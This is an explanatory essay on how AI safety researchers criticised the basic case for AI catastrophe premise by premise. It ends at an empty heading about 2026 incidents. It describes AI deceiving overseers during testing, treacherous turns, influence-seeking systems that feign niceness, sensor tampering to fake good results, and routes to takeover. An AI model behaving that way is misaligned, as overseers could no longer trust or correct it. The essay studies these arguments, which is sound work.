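# How AI safety researchers criticised the basic case for AI catastrophe, premise by premise, 2018–2022

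## What is the basic AI risk case, and who took it apart from the inside?

The basic case for AI catastrophe is the argument that superhuman AI will have goals, that those goals will be bad for humans, and that such AI will take control of the future. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, developed much of it in essays from the 2000s onwards, and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom set it out at book length in *Superintelligence* (2014). They feared an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. A stagnant dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would count, even if billions of people lived under it.

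Between 2018 and 2022, several people working on or close to AI safety went through this argument step by step and wrote down where they found it weak.

### The argument in three steps

Katja Grace, a critic of the basic case for AI catastrophe, also gave the clearest short statement of it. Her *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) broke the case into three steps ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). Grace led AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop. She based her version on many conversations and some reading rather than on any one text, and by "superhuman" she meant only somewhat more capable than the most capable human.

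Her first step is that any given superhuman system is likely to be goal-directed, meaning it tends to bring about some outcome across many circumstances. A chess program, for example, works towards checkmate whatever its opponent plays. Authors differ on how strong the tendency must be to count as goal-directedness, and much of the argument depends on where they set the threshold. Grace lists three reasons to expect goal-directed systems. They are commercially valuable, because an owner can give the machine an objective and leave the planning to it. Training may produce them even when nobody intends to. Coherence arguments may also imply that a system with some goal-directedness will acquire more.

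Suppose a shopper prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears, and pears to apples, and will pay a penny to swap any fruit for one she likes better. She starts with a pear, pays to swap it for a banana, pays again for an apple, and pays a third time for a pear. She now has what she started with, minus three pennies. She is worse off by her own standards, so she has a reason to make her preferences consistent. The coherence argument is that any agent whose choices do not fit a utility function (a single scoring of all outcomes) is open to losses of this kind and so faces pressure to fit one. An agent that fits perfectly, and always takes the option with the highest expected score, is a utility maximiser.

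Grace calls systems that push towards an outcome without being utility maximisers "pseudo-agents". One example is a thermostat that keeps a room at 68 degrees. A true utility maximiser with the same goal would, given the chance, upgrade the house, buy research and build a mining empire to make sure of it. She also imagines a house-tidying machine made of a huge number of reflexes, such as "if in the hallway, move north". It would tidy reliably, and nothing in it would push it to become more of a maximiser. She thinks humans are pseudo-agents too, somewhere on the spectrum between a thermostat and a utility maximiser.

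The second and boldest step is the claim that if people build goal-directed superhuman systems, the outcomes those systems pursue will probably be about as bad, by human lights, as an empty universe. The orthogonality thesis supports this step by holding that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. For example, a machine could outthink every living chemist and have no goal except to increase the number of paperclips. If the thesis is right, high intelligence does not guarantee good goals.

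Grace again gives three reasons. One is that useful goals which are not extinction-level bad look hard to find. Nobody has a way to point a machine at human goals, and two further claims suggest that a near miss would still be terrible:

- Instrumental convergence is the claim that many different final goals give reason to seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of these arguments for philosophers, take the example of a system whose only goal is to prove theorems. It could still use money, to hire research assistants or pay for computers. Grace's own example has one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would suit them both, until energy runs short and each needs it for their own project.
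- Value fragility is the claim that a future shaped by values slightly different from human ones would be worth almost nothing to humans. Yudkowsky's example is boredom. Leave that one ingredient out of a description of what people value, and the best future on the remaining list might be a single perfect moment, repeated for ever.

Her next reason is that goals that are useful for a while but disastrous in the end look easy to find. A system whose only goal is to maximise a company's revenue might serve the company well until it had the influence to pursue revenue in ways that wreck society. Her last reason is that even if humanity settled on acceptable goals, nobody knows how to give a powerful system a specific goal, and there are theoretical reasons to expect that machine learning will produce systems with goals other than those their trainers intended. Such a system is misaligned, meaning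 that it pursues goals its designers or users did not intend. Bales and colleagues describe a mild case in which designers rewarded a program for points in a boat-racing game, and it steered in circles collecting points instead of winning the race.

In the third step, Grace argues that bad goals lead to a bad future because a set of such systems, on a scale likely to occur, could take control from humans. She gives two ways this could happen, and the argument needs only one. Superhuman AI might destroy humanity quickly, either through extraordinary skill at technology and scheming or through an "intelligence explosion", in which AI repeatedly builds better AI. Or it might gather power and resources slowly, because greater intelligence makes both easier to get.

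The case has kept roughly this form. Grace and Young (2024), in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, list a four-step version first. The second step is worded more mildly, with AI systems steering the future in ways "at odds with" human welfare or human values, and no longer mentions an empty universe. This is easier to defend, and it leaves open how bad the result would be.

### The sudden jump in the older version

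Grace's slow route is a real change from the earlier writing. Ben Garfinkel described the standard disaster story of that writing in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (2018), a talk at a London conference of effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. In that story, a single AI system makes a massive jump and within a short period outstrips every other system and every human. Researchers then give it a quite simple goal, which it pursues single-handedly, against its designers' fuller intentions. In the toy version, the owner of a paperclip factory types in "maximize paperclip production", and the machine takes over the world's resources to make paperclips.

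The jump is a discontinuity, meaning a sudden large rise in one system's capability rather than gradual progress across many systems. An example would be one laboratory's program going in a month from the level of a good student to beyond every expert and every rival machine. The jump matters because it could give one system a decisive strategic advantage, which is enough superiority over all rivals to take complete control of the world. The paperclip machine has this advantage, since nobody can stop it. Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, found that two more of Bostrom's claims depend on the discontinuity assumption: that nobody could fix misaligned AI by trial and error, and that there would be a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well while it is weak and turns on its makers once it is strong.

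### The critics and where they stood

In order of their first contribution, the main critics were these.

- Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, gave his talk in 2018. He went through the arguments again in a long interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation within effective altruism, which released it in 2020, about a year after he had recorded it.
- Rohin Shah, a doctoral student at Berkeley and the writer of the *Alignment Newsletter*, argued in 2018 and 2019 that coherence arguments do not by themselves imply dangerous AI. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* has a summary of his main point, which is that any behaviour at all fits some utility function.
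- Eric Drexler, also at the Future of Humanity Institute and famous earlier for his work on nanotechnology, published a book-length report in January 2019. He had been sharing drafts of it since December 2016.
- Richard Ngo, a research engineer at DeepMind who later began a doctorate at Cambridge, sorted the arguments into at least six distinct ones in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019). He then rebuilt the case himself in a report of September 2020, *AGI safety from first principles* (AGI is artificial general intelligence).
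- Tom Adamczewski wrote his history of the arguments while at the Future of Humanity Institute and published it in May 2019.
- Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, completed a long restatement in 2021, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) in its later public edition. He avoided utility maximisation and put a probability on each premise.
- Katja Grace published her list of gaps in August 2022.

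Drexler (2019) offered the most complete alternative in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a model called comprehensive AI services (CAIS). In this model, general intelligence is a property of many task-performing systems taken together, including systems that develop new services, and agents are one kind of product. His standard example is a superb translation system, which might draw on psychology, history and chemistry, but whose task ends when it has turned one text into another. Drexler saw little to gain from modelling such a system as an agent with plans for the future of the world.

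These critics were insiders who worked in or near the field and had read the arguments closely, and most of them still thought the risk worth working on. Three of the seven worked at the institute that Bostrom directed. Garfinkel ended his talk by saying that he was fairly optimistic about working in AI safety and governance. He said there were plausible ways to have an effect, and that probably fewer than a hundred people in the world were working on the technical or governance problems with the very long term in view. He held the same position two years later, when 80,000 Hours' *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* introduced him as a supporter of the field's expansion who thought its classic arguments had received too little scrutiny given the money and careers that depended on them. Drexler gave a whole section of his report to the "ample risks" of a world of AI services,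 including help for bad actors and an easier path to dangerous agents.

Garfinkel thought the criticism came from insiders because hardly anyone else was writing it. AI researchers who came across a summary of the argument tended to find it implausible and move on without explaining point by point where it failed, and non-experts were afraid of sounding ignorant. But insiders are a biased sample, since people who thought the whole argument hopeless were unlikely to join the field. Garfinkel raised a similar concern, warning that the community's members might be biased because AI was fun to talk about and had become part of their culture. The critics stayed worried, but this is therefore only modest evidence that the worry is justified. Their doubts about particular steps in the argument deserve more weight, because those doubts went against what the people around them believed.

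The critics also disagreed with one another. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), Grace argued directly against Shah. Ngo, who had talked with Drexler several times and read most of his report, called its ideas important in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) but doubted many of its conclusions.

### Gaps and refutations

Finding a gap in an argument shows that its premises, as stated, do not establish its conclusion, but it does not show that the conclusion is false. Suppose a detective concludes that the butler is the thief because he had a key. If the cook also had a key, the detective's reasoning has a gap, but the butler may still be the thief. A photograph of the butler in another city that night would refute the conclusion.

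Nearly all of the critics' objections point to gaps in the argument and do not show that its conclusion is false. Grace says explicitly that she might call something a gap even if she thinks someone could probably fill it, because she does not know what would fill it. Garfinkel said that none of his concerns were meant to be decisive. Even Drexler, who came closest to denying a premise outright, did not conclude that advanced AI would be safe.

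How much a gap in the argument matters depends on how confident a conclusion the argument has to support. If a reader gives each of Grace's three steps a 90 per cent probability, assuming the earlier steps hold, the conclusion has a probability of about 73 per cent. At 50 per cent a step, it has a probability of about 12 per cent, which is far from both certainty and zero. Grace herself thought enough of the uncertainties might resolve in the dangerous direction to make existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but she could not see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely. Bales and colleagues advise readers to treat the arguments as aiming at plausibility, not proof. Carlsmith accepts even less for some purposes. In a 2024 passage that AI Impacts reproduces, he calls the shortest version of the case, that AI would be like a second and more powerful species, "very far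 from airtight logic", but says he often uses it anyway when he has only two sentences.

One of Grace's objections applies to the whole argument. She restated it with corporations in place of AI systems. Corporations pursue goals that are not quite human goals, and large firms can do things far beyond any individual, yet few people expect them to end humanity. A defender can reply that corporations consist of humans who can restrain them, or that they are not smart or coherent enough. Grace accepts that such differences may exist, but objects that the basic case needs to state them as premises and does not. This is a strong objection to the three steps as written, but it does not settle whether AI is dangerous.

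### Pictures to compare with events

After each gap, Grace described what the world might look like if that gap matters, which makes her list unusually useful years later. If AI systems are only weakly goal-directed, a system with the job of making Walmart profitable draws up plans and forecasts rather than building nanotechnology to manipulate everyone's brains. If the forces towards goal-directedness are weak, most demand is for systems like GPT or DALL-E, which turn an input into an output, and training never produces an agent unexpectedly. If small differences in values are tolerable, someone who heard only a system's intentions could not guess whether they came from an AI or a human. If individual intelligence is not the main source of power, each somewhat superhuman system contributes more to technology than the best human geniuses, but other people buy its work and its human owners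 keep the proceeds.

Readers can now compare these pictures with what has happened since August 2022, but some are better tests than others. A single clear case would refute the claim that training never produces an agent unexpectedly. Most of the others describe a world that already contains superhuman systems, and before such systems arrive, the world may look much the same whether or not the gap matters. The picture of AI labour enriching its owners is also compatible with trouble later on. Grace acknowledges that as the systems grow more powerful, they might take control in the long run if nothing else changes.

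Drexler has made this kind of comparison for his own report. Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he judged that his abstract model of AI development fitted reality quite well, even though large language models, the technology behind chatbots, were far from anything he had anticipated. But he was assessing his own work, and a model that abstract could have fitted many other outcomes too.

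## Had the arguments for AI risk changed by 2019?

The published arguments for worrying about AI changed a good deal between 2014 and 2019, and two of the critics, Ngo and Adamczewski, recorded the change as it happened. The case that Grace criticised in 2022 had already been revised.

Adamczewski found that Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* combined three features. Bostrom located the danger in the alignment problem, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its designers intend. He assumed a discontinuity, or sudden jump in AI progress, and concluded that an existential catastrophe was likely. By 2019 other people were arguing for work on AI risk without one or more of these features. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, and Katja Grace still located the danger in the alignment problem but did not assume a discontinuity. They argued that even if progress is gradual,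 AI systems with the wrong aims could spread through the economy until human values no longer shaped the future.

Others gave up the focus on alignment as well. They worried that people would misuse AI, that it would make war between great powers more likely, or that competition would erode value, because firms or states willing to sacrifice what they care about to win would push out those that are not.

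| Argument | Alignment problem as the source? | Needs a sudden jump? | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's *Superintelligence* | Yes | Yes | Likely |
| Gradual loss of control (Christiano, Grace) | Yes | No | Left open |
| Misuse | No | No | Rarely on that scale |
| Great-power war | No | No | Rarely on that scale |
| Value erosion through competition | No | No | Rarely on that scale |

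In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about existential risk from AI, Christiano returned to the question he had left open. He guessed that failure to align AI makes the future 10 or 20 per cent worse in expectation, a figure that allows for the chance that nothing goes wrong. If he knew that humanity would fail at alignment as badly as it could, he would expect a loss close to 100 per cent. That would be an existential catastrophe even if people survived, so a gradual failure could still be severe.

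Adamczewski also complained that people had generally made the newer arguments in less detail than the early ones, and that it was often unclear which argument motivated whom. One reader of his essay noted that he had omitted people who think a jump is improbable but not improbable enough to ignore. Someone who gives it a one-in-ten chance may still work on AI because of the old argument, so what people publish is an imperfect guide to why they are worried.

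### Christiano's two stories

The main newer argument came from *What failure looks like* (2019), a blog post by Christiano. He told a two-part story of AI catastrophe as an alternative to one he thought unlikely, in which a single malicious system surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone.

The first part is about measurement. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, and a machine can do the same on a far larger scale. But if the campaigner wants to help Bob work out whether a vote for Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, trial and error won't work, because she can't quickly measure whether she has succeeded.

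Christiano expected machine learning to widen the gap between these two kinds of task, leading to a failure he called "going out with a whimper". Society would get much better at reducing reported crime, for example, without getting equally good at preventing crime. For a while people would notice such failures and choose better measures. Eventually the whole system would become too complicated for human reasoning to repair, and repairs would depend on machines pursuing measurable targets. A state that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. People really would be getting richer for a time, so educated people would disagree about whether anything was wrong, and there might never be a time when everyone agreed that something was.

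The second part is about systems that seek influence. Training searches through a vast number of strategies and keeps those that score well. A strategy aimed at gaining influence would also score well, because doing the task well is a good way to gain influence. For the same reason, an ambitious employee who only wants to run the company one day may do excellent work for years. Screening could make matters worse, because an overseer who promotes systems that seem nice rewards them for seeming nice, whether or not they are.

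Christiano said he did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. One reason to expect them often is that many different goals lead to influence-seeking, while the intended goal is a narrow target. But training makes gradual changes to systems that already work, so it might reach roughly the right behaviour before any system was sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. On balance he found it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default.

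Early on, these systems would make themselves useful. A few might fail openly, as when an automated company takes the money and runs, but a society that was good at stopping small failures might never get a medium-sized warning. A war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster could then leave society unable to recover if many automated systems failed together. The systems would then have more to gain from the aftermath than from continued good behaviour, and one failure would set off others. Christiano called this "going out with a bang", though he thought it could also happen quietly, with military leaders giving an order one day and finding that it was not carried out.

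The second part is recognisably Bostrom's treacherous turn, spread over many systems instead of one, and a later reviewer of the post read it that way. The first part differs more from the older writing. It is also a weaker argument for catastrophe, because Christiano accepts that people could reasonably dispute whether the AI systems' long-term purposes were much worse than those of a public company's shareholders.

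Both parts also need an explanation of why people would not correct faulty systems while those systems were still weak. Rohin Shah, discussing Adamczewski's essay, answered that an obvious fault can still be hard to fix, and that a slightly misaligned system may be too useful to give up. He still expected humanity to manage, but admitted that this was mostly a general faith in people's ability to deal with problems, and that nobody had a good specific account of how they would deal with this one.

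### Ngo's six arguments

Ngo wrote *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* in January 2019, after a conference where the other participants' reasons for caring about AI safety were more varied than he had expected. It lists six separate arguments, roughly from the most specific to the most general, and a reader can accept any one of them and reject the rest.

- **Maximisers are dangerous.** Nobody can write down a utility function that captures human values, and a superintelligent system maximising any other function would seize control before anyone could correct it.
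- **The target loading problem.** Even if people knew exactly what they wanted a superintelligent agent to do, nobody knows how to build one that tries to do it.
- **The prosaic alignment problem.** AI built without any new understanding of intelligence could come to dominate the economy, and competition would punish anyone who slowed down to align it.
- **The human safety problem.** No person or known institution would stay trustworthy with absolute power over very long periods, so an AI that faithfully carried out human values would not be enough.
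- **Misuse and vulnerabilities.** People could use perfectly obedient AI to invent weapons, entrench a tyranny or make enormous mistakes.
- **Large impacts.** AI will probably change the world so much that it is worth finding out how to steer the change, even if nobody can yet say what form it will take.

The difference between the first two arguments is the most important technical change in the period. In the first, a person specifies the wrong goal, like the owner of the paperclip factory. In the second, the error can arise without anyone writing down a goal. Trainers supply examples and rewards, and the network may extrapolate from them differently than a human would. Ngo compares this to evolution, which selected humans for spreading their genes, yet humans want many other things.

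Garfinkel, writing as a critic, had noticed the same mismatch in 2018. In the older stories, a system becomes very capable and then receives a goal, whereas in machine learning the feedback comes first and the system becomes more capable in response to it. Both versions end in the same bad outcome, but they need different evidence. Showing that a machine can understand a vague instruction would weaken the first argument but do little to the second, which is about what the machine is trying to do.

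Ngo was not reassured that there were six arguments for one conclusion, because weak arguments are easy to make up and, he wrote, a single strong one is worth more than all of them. He also offered a comparison in the field's favour, which he credited to the researcher Beth Barnes. Before nuclear weapons existed, people could have feared deliberate use, accidental use, a chain reaction much larger than expected, or political instability. An anti-nuclear movement in the 1930s might have been just as divided about its reasons, but its overall concern would still have been sound.

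The comparison fits a field that holds several arguments at once better than one that replaces one argument with another, and AI safety had done some of both. There was still a variety of arguments in 2024, when Grace and Young listed ten. Ngo, however, came to regard his first three arguments, together with a strong form of the sixth, as parts of a single argument.

### Justification drift

Garfinkel had named the worry before either Ngo or Adamczewski wrote about it. In his 2018 talk he warned of "justification drift", in which a community's interest in AI stays constant while its reasons change. He compared it to a "check engine light", a signal to look for motivated reasoning. He thought the field was especially exposed to it because people trying to influence the very long-run future get so little feedback on how well they are doing.

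Some readers agreed. In *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's "How sure are we about this AI stuff?"* one of them called the point "quite apt" and gave the example of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. The reader said the case for the institute's views increasingly relied on new material, including the possibility that training creates systems with aims of their own, and the existence of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model misclassify them.

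Garfinkel went further in an interview that 80,000 Hours released in 2020, saying that the newer case rested on a few blog posts. He was describing the situation when the interview was recorded, in roughly 2019, when *What failure looks like* was only a few months old. He also argued that if the community had overlooked important problems in the classic arguments until recently, it should doubt its ability to judge the new ones.

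Ngo had made a similar point in his list. Wei Dai, who had taken part in the early discussions, objected that it was unfair to the field's founders. Dai said that Yudkowsky had worried about flaws in human values from early on, and that some of the first writers had feared a world of many competing AI systems as well as a world with one, but that they had written less about these worries. Ngo apologised, said he had meant the field as a whole, and offered three possible explanations of the shift, which could all be partly true.

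1. The original proponents still believed their arguments, but newcomers whom those arguments had attracted then rejected them and found others.
2. Some of the original proponents had changed their minds.
3. Readers had misunderstood the original proponents, or the proponents had stressed some of their beliefs at the expense of others, so that only the emphasis had changed.

Ngo thought the first two explanations would be weak evidence against the importance of AI safety, while a mere change of emphasis would not. He doubted that any one of the three explained the whole shift. The first has some support, since some people continued to defend the older version. Years later, according to *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* ("FOOM" is slang for an intelligence explosion), several reviewers of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares still found that it assumed a jump.

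A commenter replied to Ngo that people in any healthy field change their minds, so the shift counts against the field only if it is larger than one would expect if the problem were real. Ngo answered that he had found more change than he expected, so he had slightly lowered his opinion of the original arguments, from incredibly good to very good.

The commenter was right to compare how often a field would show this much change if its problem were real with how often it would if the problem were imaginary. Suppose the rates are 60 per cent for a real problem and 80 per cent for an imaginary one. A reader who began at even odds should then lower the probability that the problem is real to about 43 per cent. Nobody has measured the two rates, but they would have to be much further apart for the change in arguments alone to settle whether the problem is real.

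### Correction or rationalisation

The most developed reply to Garfinkel came from a commenter on his interview, who held that the old arguments were sound in the abstract but that people had applied them too directly. On this view, the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence are both true, and any argument for AI risk needs them, but they never showed by themselves that real AI systems would have dangerous goals. The commenter thought early writers had mistaken a rough sketch for the whole argument, and that newer writers had kept the sketch and added the missing premises, much as researchers in a young science fill in a vague first picture.

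Garfinkel accepted a large part of this. He said he did not object to either thesis as people usually state it, only to the idea that the two were nearly enough to establish a high level of risk. But he thought the claim that growth will speed up in a sudden, extreme and localised way might simply be mistaken.

He also agreed that the old and new arguments share an intuitive core: if people build systems more powerful than themselves, and the systems' goals differ from theirs in subtle but important ways, people will be unable to stop them. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* has almost the same core, and Carlsmith cites it against the claim that the arguments had drifted. He thought they had shifted in places, but that for him and various people he knew the basic thrust had been "pretty constant" and had never depended on a sudden jump.

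The two men therefore disagree less about the history than about how strong a conclusion the core of the case can support. Garfinkel was unsure that anyone could turn that core into a rigorous argument. The core is general enough to survive the loss of almost any detailed premise, so its survival is weak evidence that it is true.

Honest correction and rationalisation can produce the same text, but timing should help tell them apart. Reasons that appear only after critics have damaged the old ones are suspicious, and the field mostly does well on this test. Dai remembered several of the concerns from the early days, and Christiano wrote in his post that none of the concerns he raised were novel. However, memories of unpublished conversations are hard to check, and Garfinkel noted in 2018 that many of the arguments existed only in private.

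The arguments may also have changed in response to progress in AI. Most of the classic writing came before the rise of deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data and underlies most modern AI. Another commenter on Ngo's list suggested that as narrow systems succeeded at more tasks, people found it easier to imagine building a superintelligence piece by piece, and no longer needed a self-improving machine to explain how one could arise. Keeping the paperclip story unchanged through those years would have been more worrying than revising it.

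Someone who expected catastrophe because of a sudden jump in AI capabilities, but no longer expects the jump, should become less confident of catastrophe unless an equally strong argument replaces the old one. Adamczewski's comparison shows some of this, since the newer arguments mostly reach weaker conclusions. But the practical conclusion, that more people should work on AI, did not weaken with them. This looks like the drift Garfinkel described, but it could also be reasonable, because so few people were working on the problem that it could still be badly neglected even after a large fall in the estimated risk.

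The hardest test for the newer arguments is whether evidence could show them to be wrong. It could for the second part of Christiano's story, which depends on training routinely producing influence-seeking systems and on people being unable to select against them. Researchers can look for both. The first part is much harder to check, because it predicts a long period in which people grow richer and disagree about whether anything is wrong, and a world in no danger might look the same.

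On these tests, the change in the arguments looks more like correction than rationalisation. Garfinkel's complaint about the newer case as it stood in 2019 holds either way, because that case rested on a few recent blog posts that had not yet received the scrutiny that exposed the gaps in Bostrom's book.

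## Does the case need a sudden jump in capability?

Adamczewski found that much of Bostrom's argument rested on one AI system making a sudden jump in capability. Without that jump, the argument needs another reason why nobody would catch up with a dangerous system or correct it in time.

Bostrom held that the first superintelligent system could gain a decisive strategic advantage simply by being first. That depends on how fast capability rises. Suppose one laboratory is two months ahead of its nearest rival. If AI takes ten years to go from human level to far beyond it, a two-month lead gives little advantage, because the rival's system is always nearly as good. If the same rise takes a week, the leader has a superintelligent system while the rival is still weeks away from human level.

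A sudden jump also rules out trial and error. Engineers usually make a technology safe by building it, watching it fail on a small scale and fixing it. This requires a version powerful enough to show the fault but too weak to do much damage, and a system that goes straight from harmless to unstoppable never passes through that stage.

A sudden jump in capability can also make deception before release fatal. In Bostrom's story of the treacherous turn, researchers test an AI in a sandbox, a closed environment, and release it because it has behaved better as it grew more intelligent. If the first system that deceives its makers can already defeat them, they can't learn from the mistake.

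### The brain in a box

Garfinkel said in his 2018 talk that it was not clear why anyone should expect such jumps. He developed the objection in his interview with 80,000 Hours, where he called the usual picture the "brain in a box", a phrase he took from Yudkowsky. In this picture, AI is limited for a long time to narrow products, such as self-driving cars and programs that diagnose disease from images, and the world changes little. Then, within a day or perhaps a month, someone has a single system with roughly the abilities of a human mind.

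People often confuse this leap with a later one, from human level to something radically smarter. To distinguish them, Garfinkel coined "sudden emergence" for the arrival of the brain in the box and "explosive aftermath" for what may follow, according to the wiki page *Sudden emergence*. Writers had discussed the aftermath at length, but Garfinkel had found very little in print on why sudden emergence should happen. As far as he could remember, *Superintelligence* never directly compared the likelihood of sudden emergence with that of a gradual path. One listener objected, in a long recorded reply, that several of the arguments Garfinkel criticised were not in Bostrom's book.

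Garfinkel's alternative was a "smooth expansion", in which AI systems learn each year to do some tasks that no AI could do before. One year a program beats the best human chess player, and in another a program matches ordinary people at recognising certain images. Individual systems also gradually become broader, more independent and able to act over longer periods. Eventually one system can do everything a person can. By then it is far better than people at most tasks, and the world is full of other highly capable systems.

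Howie Lempel, the interviewer, asked whether one of the narrow systems might be good at programming AI and so bring about the jump anyway. Garfinkel answered that science is not a single task. Making better computer chips, for example, involves designing them, building factories and obtaining materials, among other jobs. AI would take over these jobs a few at a time, so science would not switch from human to automated in a single year. This is more convincing for chips than for software, because a program that improves AI code doesn't have to build a factory. The listener who recorded the reply thought Lempel should have pressed harder, since he had asked about programming and got an answer about science in general.

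Garfinkel put the chance of a really large jump below 10 per cent, though he admitted that the number was somewhat made up. He treated speed as a separate question. He gave at least a one-in-three chance that the world would eventually change radically faster than it does now, just as it now changes radically faster than it did a few centuries ago. But he saw a less than 5 per cent chance that the shift to this pace would take two years or less. He also accepted that anyone who expected AI to make human labour irrelevant within ten years had to expect some kind of jump.

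### Time to prepare, and small failures first

The first benefit Garfinkel saw in gradual progress was that people could see what was coming. Computers improve gradually, so people can be confident that they won't be 10,000 times faster tomorrow, whereas nobody can predict the day a mathematician will find a proof. Researchers would have time to do useful work in advance, and governments would have time to set up institutions. He did not think this would be enough by itself. People can see climate change coming and still do too little about it, though they are better off than if the climate had changed overnight.

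Garfinkel also expected small safety failures to come before large ones. If a common training method tended to produce systems that deceive their overseers, and millions of systems were at work across the economy, some would deceive clumsily and someone would notice while the damage was still small. He gave the real example of a simulated robotic gripper that was supposed to handle an object but learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only looked as if it was touching the object. Engineers who catch faults like this can test remedies on crude systems and adjust those remedies for better systems. They can also use some AI systems to check others.

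Lempel objected that an intelligent system might not lie until it was confident it would get away with it. Garfinkel replied that lying takes practice, and that children lie often though adults frequently catch them. A system that succeeded nine times out of ten would still be caught if there were enough copies of it. If each lie has an independent 90 per cent chance of going unnoticed, the chance that fifty all do is about 0.5 per cent.

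This reply depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Copies of one system may make the same judgement about when a lie is safe, and a system that judges well will lie only when the odds are much better than nine in ten. The reply is therefore strong against systems that judge their chances badly, but weaker against the kind Bostrom described, which judges them well. Garfinkel's main point was that systems with poor judgement should appear first, though he agreed that this becomes less certain the faster progress is.

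Gradual progress could also make AI harder to control. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a gradual "takeoff", the passage from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it. In this scenario, people would have time to test systems slightly below human level and to involve governments, and they wouldn't have to get everything right in advance. But political and economic competition would decide most of the outcome, and no one could control it from a single place, whereas in the brain-in-a-box story one laboratory's decision could settle it.

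### The usual grounds for expecting speed

Grace questions the two most common arguments for a very fast rise in capability. The first is that AI will build better AI, which will build still better AI. She accepts that this is a feedback loop, but points out that feedback loops run at very different rates. Technology already helps people to improve technology, and this has not produced an explosion. A confident prediction of disaster needs evidence that this loop is fast.

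Suppose the first generation of AI designed by AI takes twelve months to build, and each later generation takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. Ten generations then take about six and a half years, which is a feedback loop but doesn't look like an intelligence explosion. If each generation instead takes half as long as the one before, the feedback loop does look like an intelligence explosion, because ten generations take just under two years and the last takes less than a day.

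The second argument is that human brains differ only a little from chimpanzee brains, yet humans have been to the moon, so a small step beyond human level might bring another enormous gain. Grace answers that the small difference may include whatever helps people to communicate. Humans would then owe their success to sharing and accumulating discoveries, and a slightly better brain would not repeat the gain. Even if a single powerful mental ability separated humans from chimpanzees, AI researchers might not discover it at the same point in their progress.

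AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* adds that natural selection favoured survival and social success, not skill at the activities in which humans now far outdo apes. Developers who aimed directly at those activities might have got something humanlike but somewhat worse from a chimpanzee-sized brain, so their progress might be steadier. Garfinkel thought a careful version of the comparison with apes was the argument most likely to raise his estimate of the chance of a jump, but at the time he knew of no published version longer than a page.

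AI Impacts also examined how often technologies jump. It measures a jump by how many years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. Chess programs, for example, gained a little over five years' worth at once in 2007. Jumps of more than ten years seem to be rare, and the group had verified about five. It found no convincing reason to think a large jump was more likely in AI than this very low base rate suggests, though it called the question open. Grace led the group, so its view is not independent support for hers.

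It rejects the argument that AI could bring a sudden jump because it is easy to copy, so that thousands of human-level systems could follow the first almost immediately. All software is easy to copy. A new audio player can spread to millions of machines in a day, but on each machine it replaces a slightly worse audio player. Copying would bring a sudden change only if the first system were already far better than the software it replaced, and then the jump would have happened before the copying began.

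The base rate is disputed. A commenter on *conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* looked at 50 technologies and found that big jumps were much more common than the 5 per cent the participants kept mentioning. One of the commenter's examples, the printing press, is marked as probably wrong. The count also depends on how large a jump has to be to qualify and on the measure of progress used, so neither survey settles how likely a jump in AI is.

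### When trial and error stops working

Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein replied to Grace in 2022 with a version of the case that does not need a jump. They argued that people will keep building more capable systems because the things they want done keep getting harder. For instance, a political party whose opponent has a powerful AI for placing advertisements needs a better one to win. If this continues, some system will eventually be able to overpower humanity, even if progress is gradual.

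On this view, gradual progress helps only as long as trial and error keeps working, and Jenner and Treutlein thought it would probably stop working too soon. It could stop working because people do not notice that the results are getting worse, as in the first of Christiano's two stories, or because methods for controlling AI work well up to some level of capability and then fail quite suddenly.

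They illustrated the problem with a system whose trainers judge its work by sensor readings. A weak system can get good readings only by doing the work, but a stronger one might also get them by tampering with the sensors, and the trainers would reward either method equally. A smooth rise in capability can therefore cause a sudden failure of safety once tampering becomes possible, and the readings would look just as good afterwards. This is the most important reply to Garfinkel, because it challenges his expectation that safety methods would carry over fairly smoothly as long as capabilities grew smoothly.

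A commenter objected that the capability needed to overpower humanity also rises, because people get better at controlling AI as they gain experience and can use some AI systems to restrain others, unless the systems collude. A modern soldier is far more powerful than an ancient one, but no single soldier can take over even a small city. One of the two authors answered that AI would probably improve much faster than people's ability to deal with it.

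The commenter doubted that a takeoff would last less than about six months, but still feared that society might adapt too slowly even with years of gradual progress and clear signs of what was coming. Another commenter thought Grace had given good reasons to expect a slow takeoff to go well, but believed that developers already could not tell whether their models were aligned, and that this would not stop them from releasing the models.

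The case can therefore hold without a jump in capability, but only if safety methods fail without enough warning or people respond too slowly to the warnings they get. Garfinkel's critique still matters for how confident anyone should be in the case, because a jump would have made both problems almost unavoidable.

### Capability trends and the incidents of 2026

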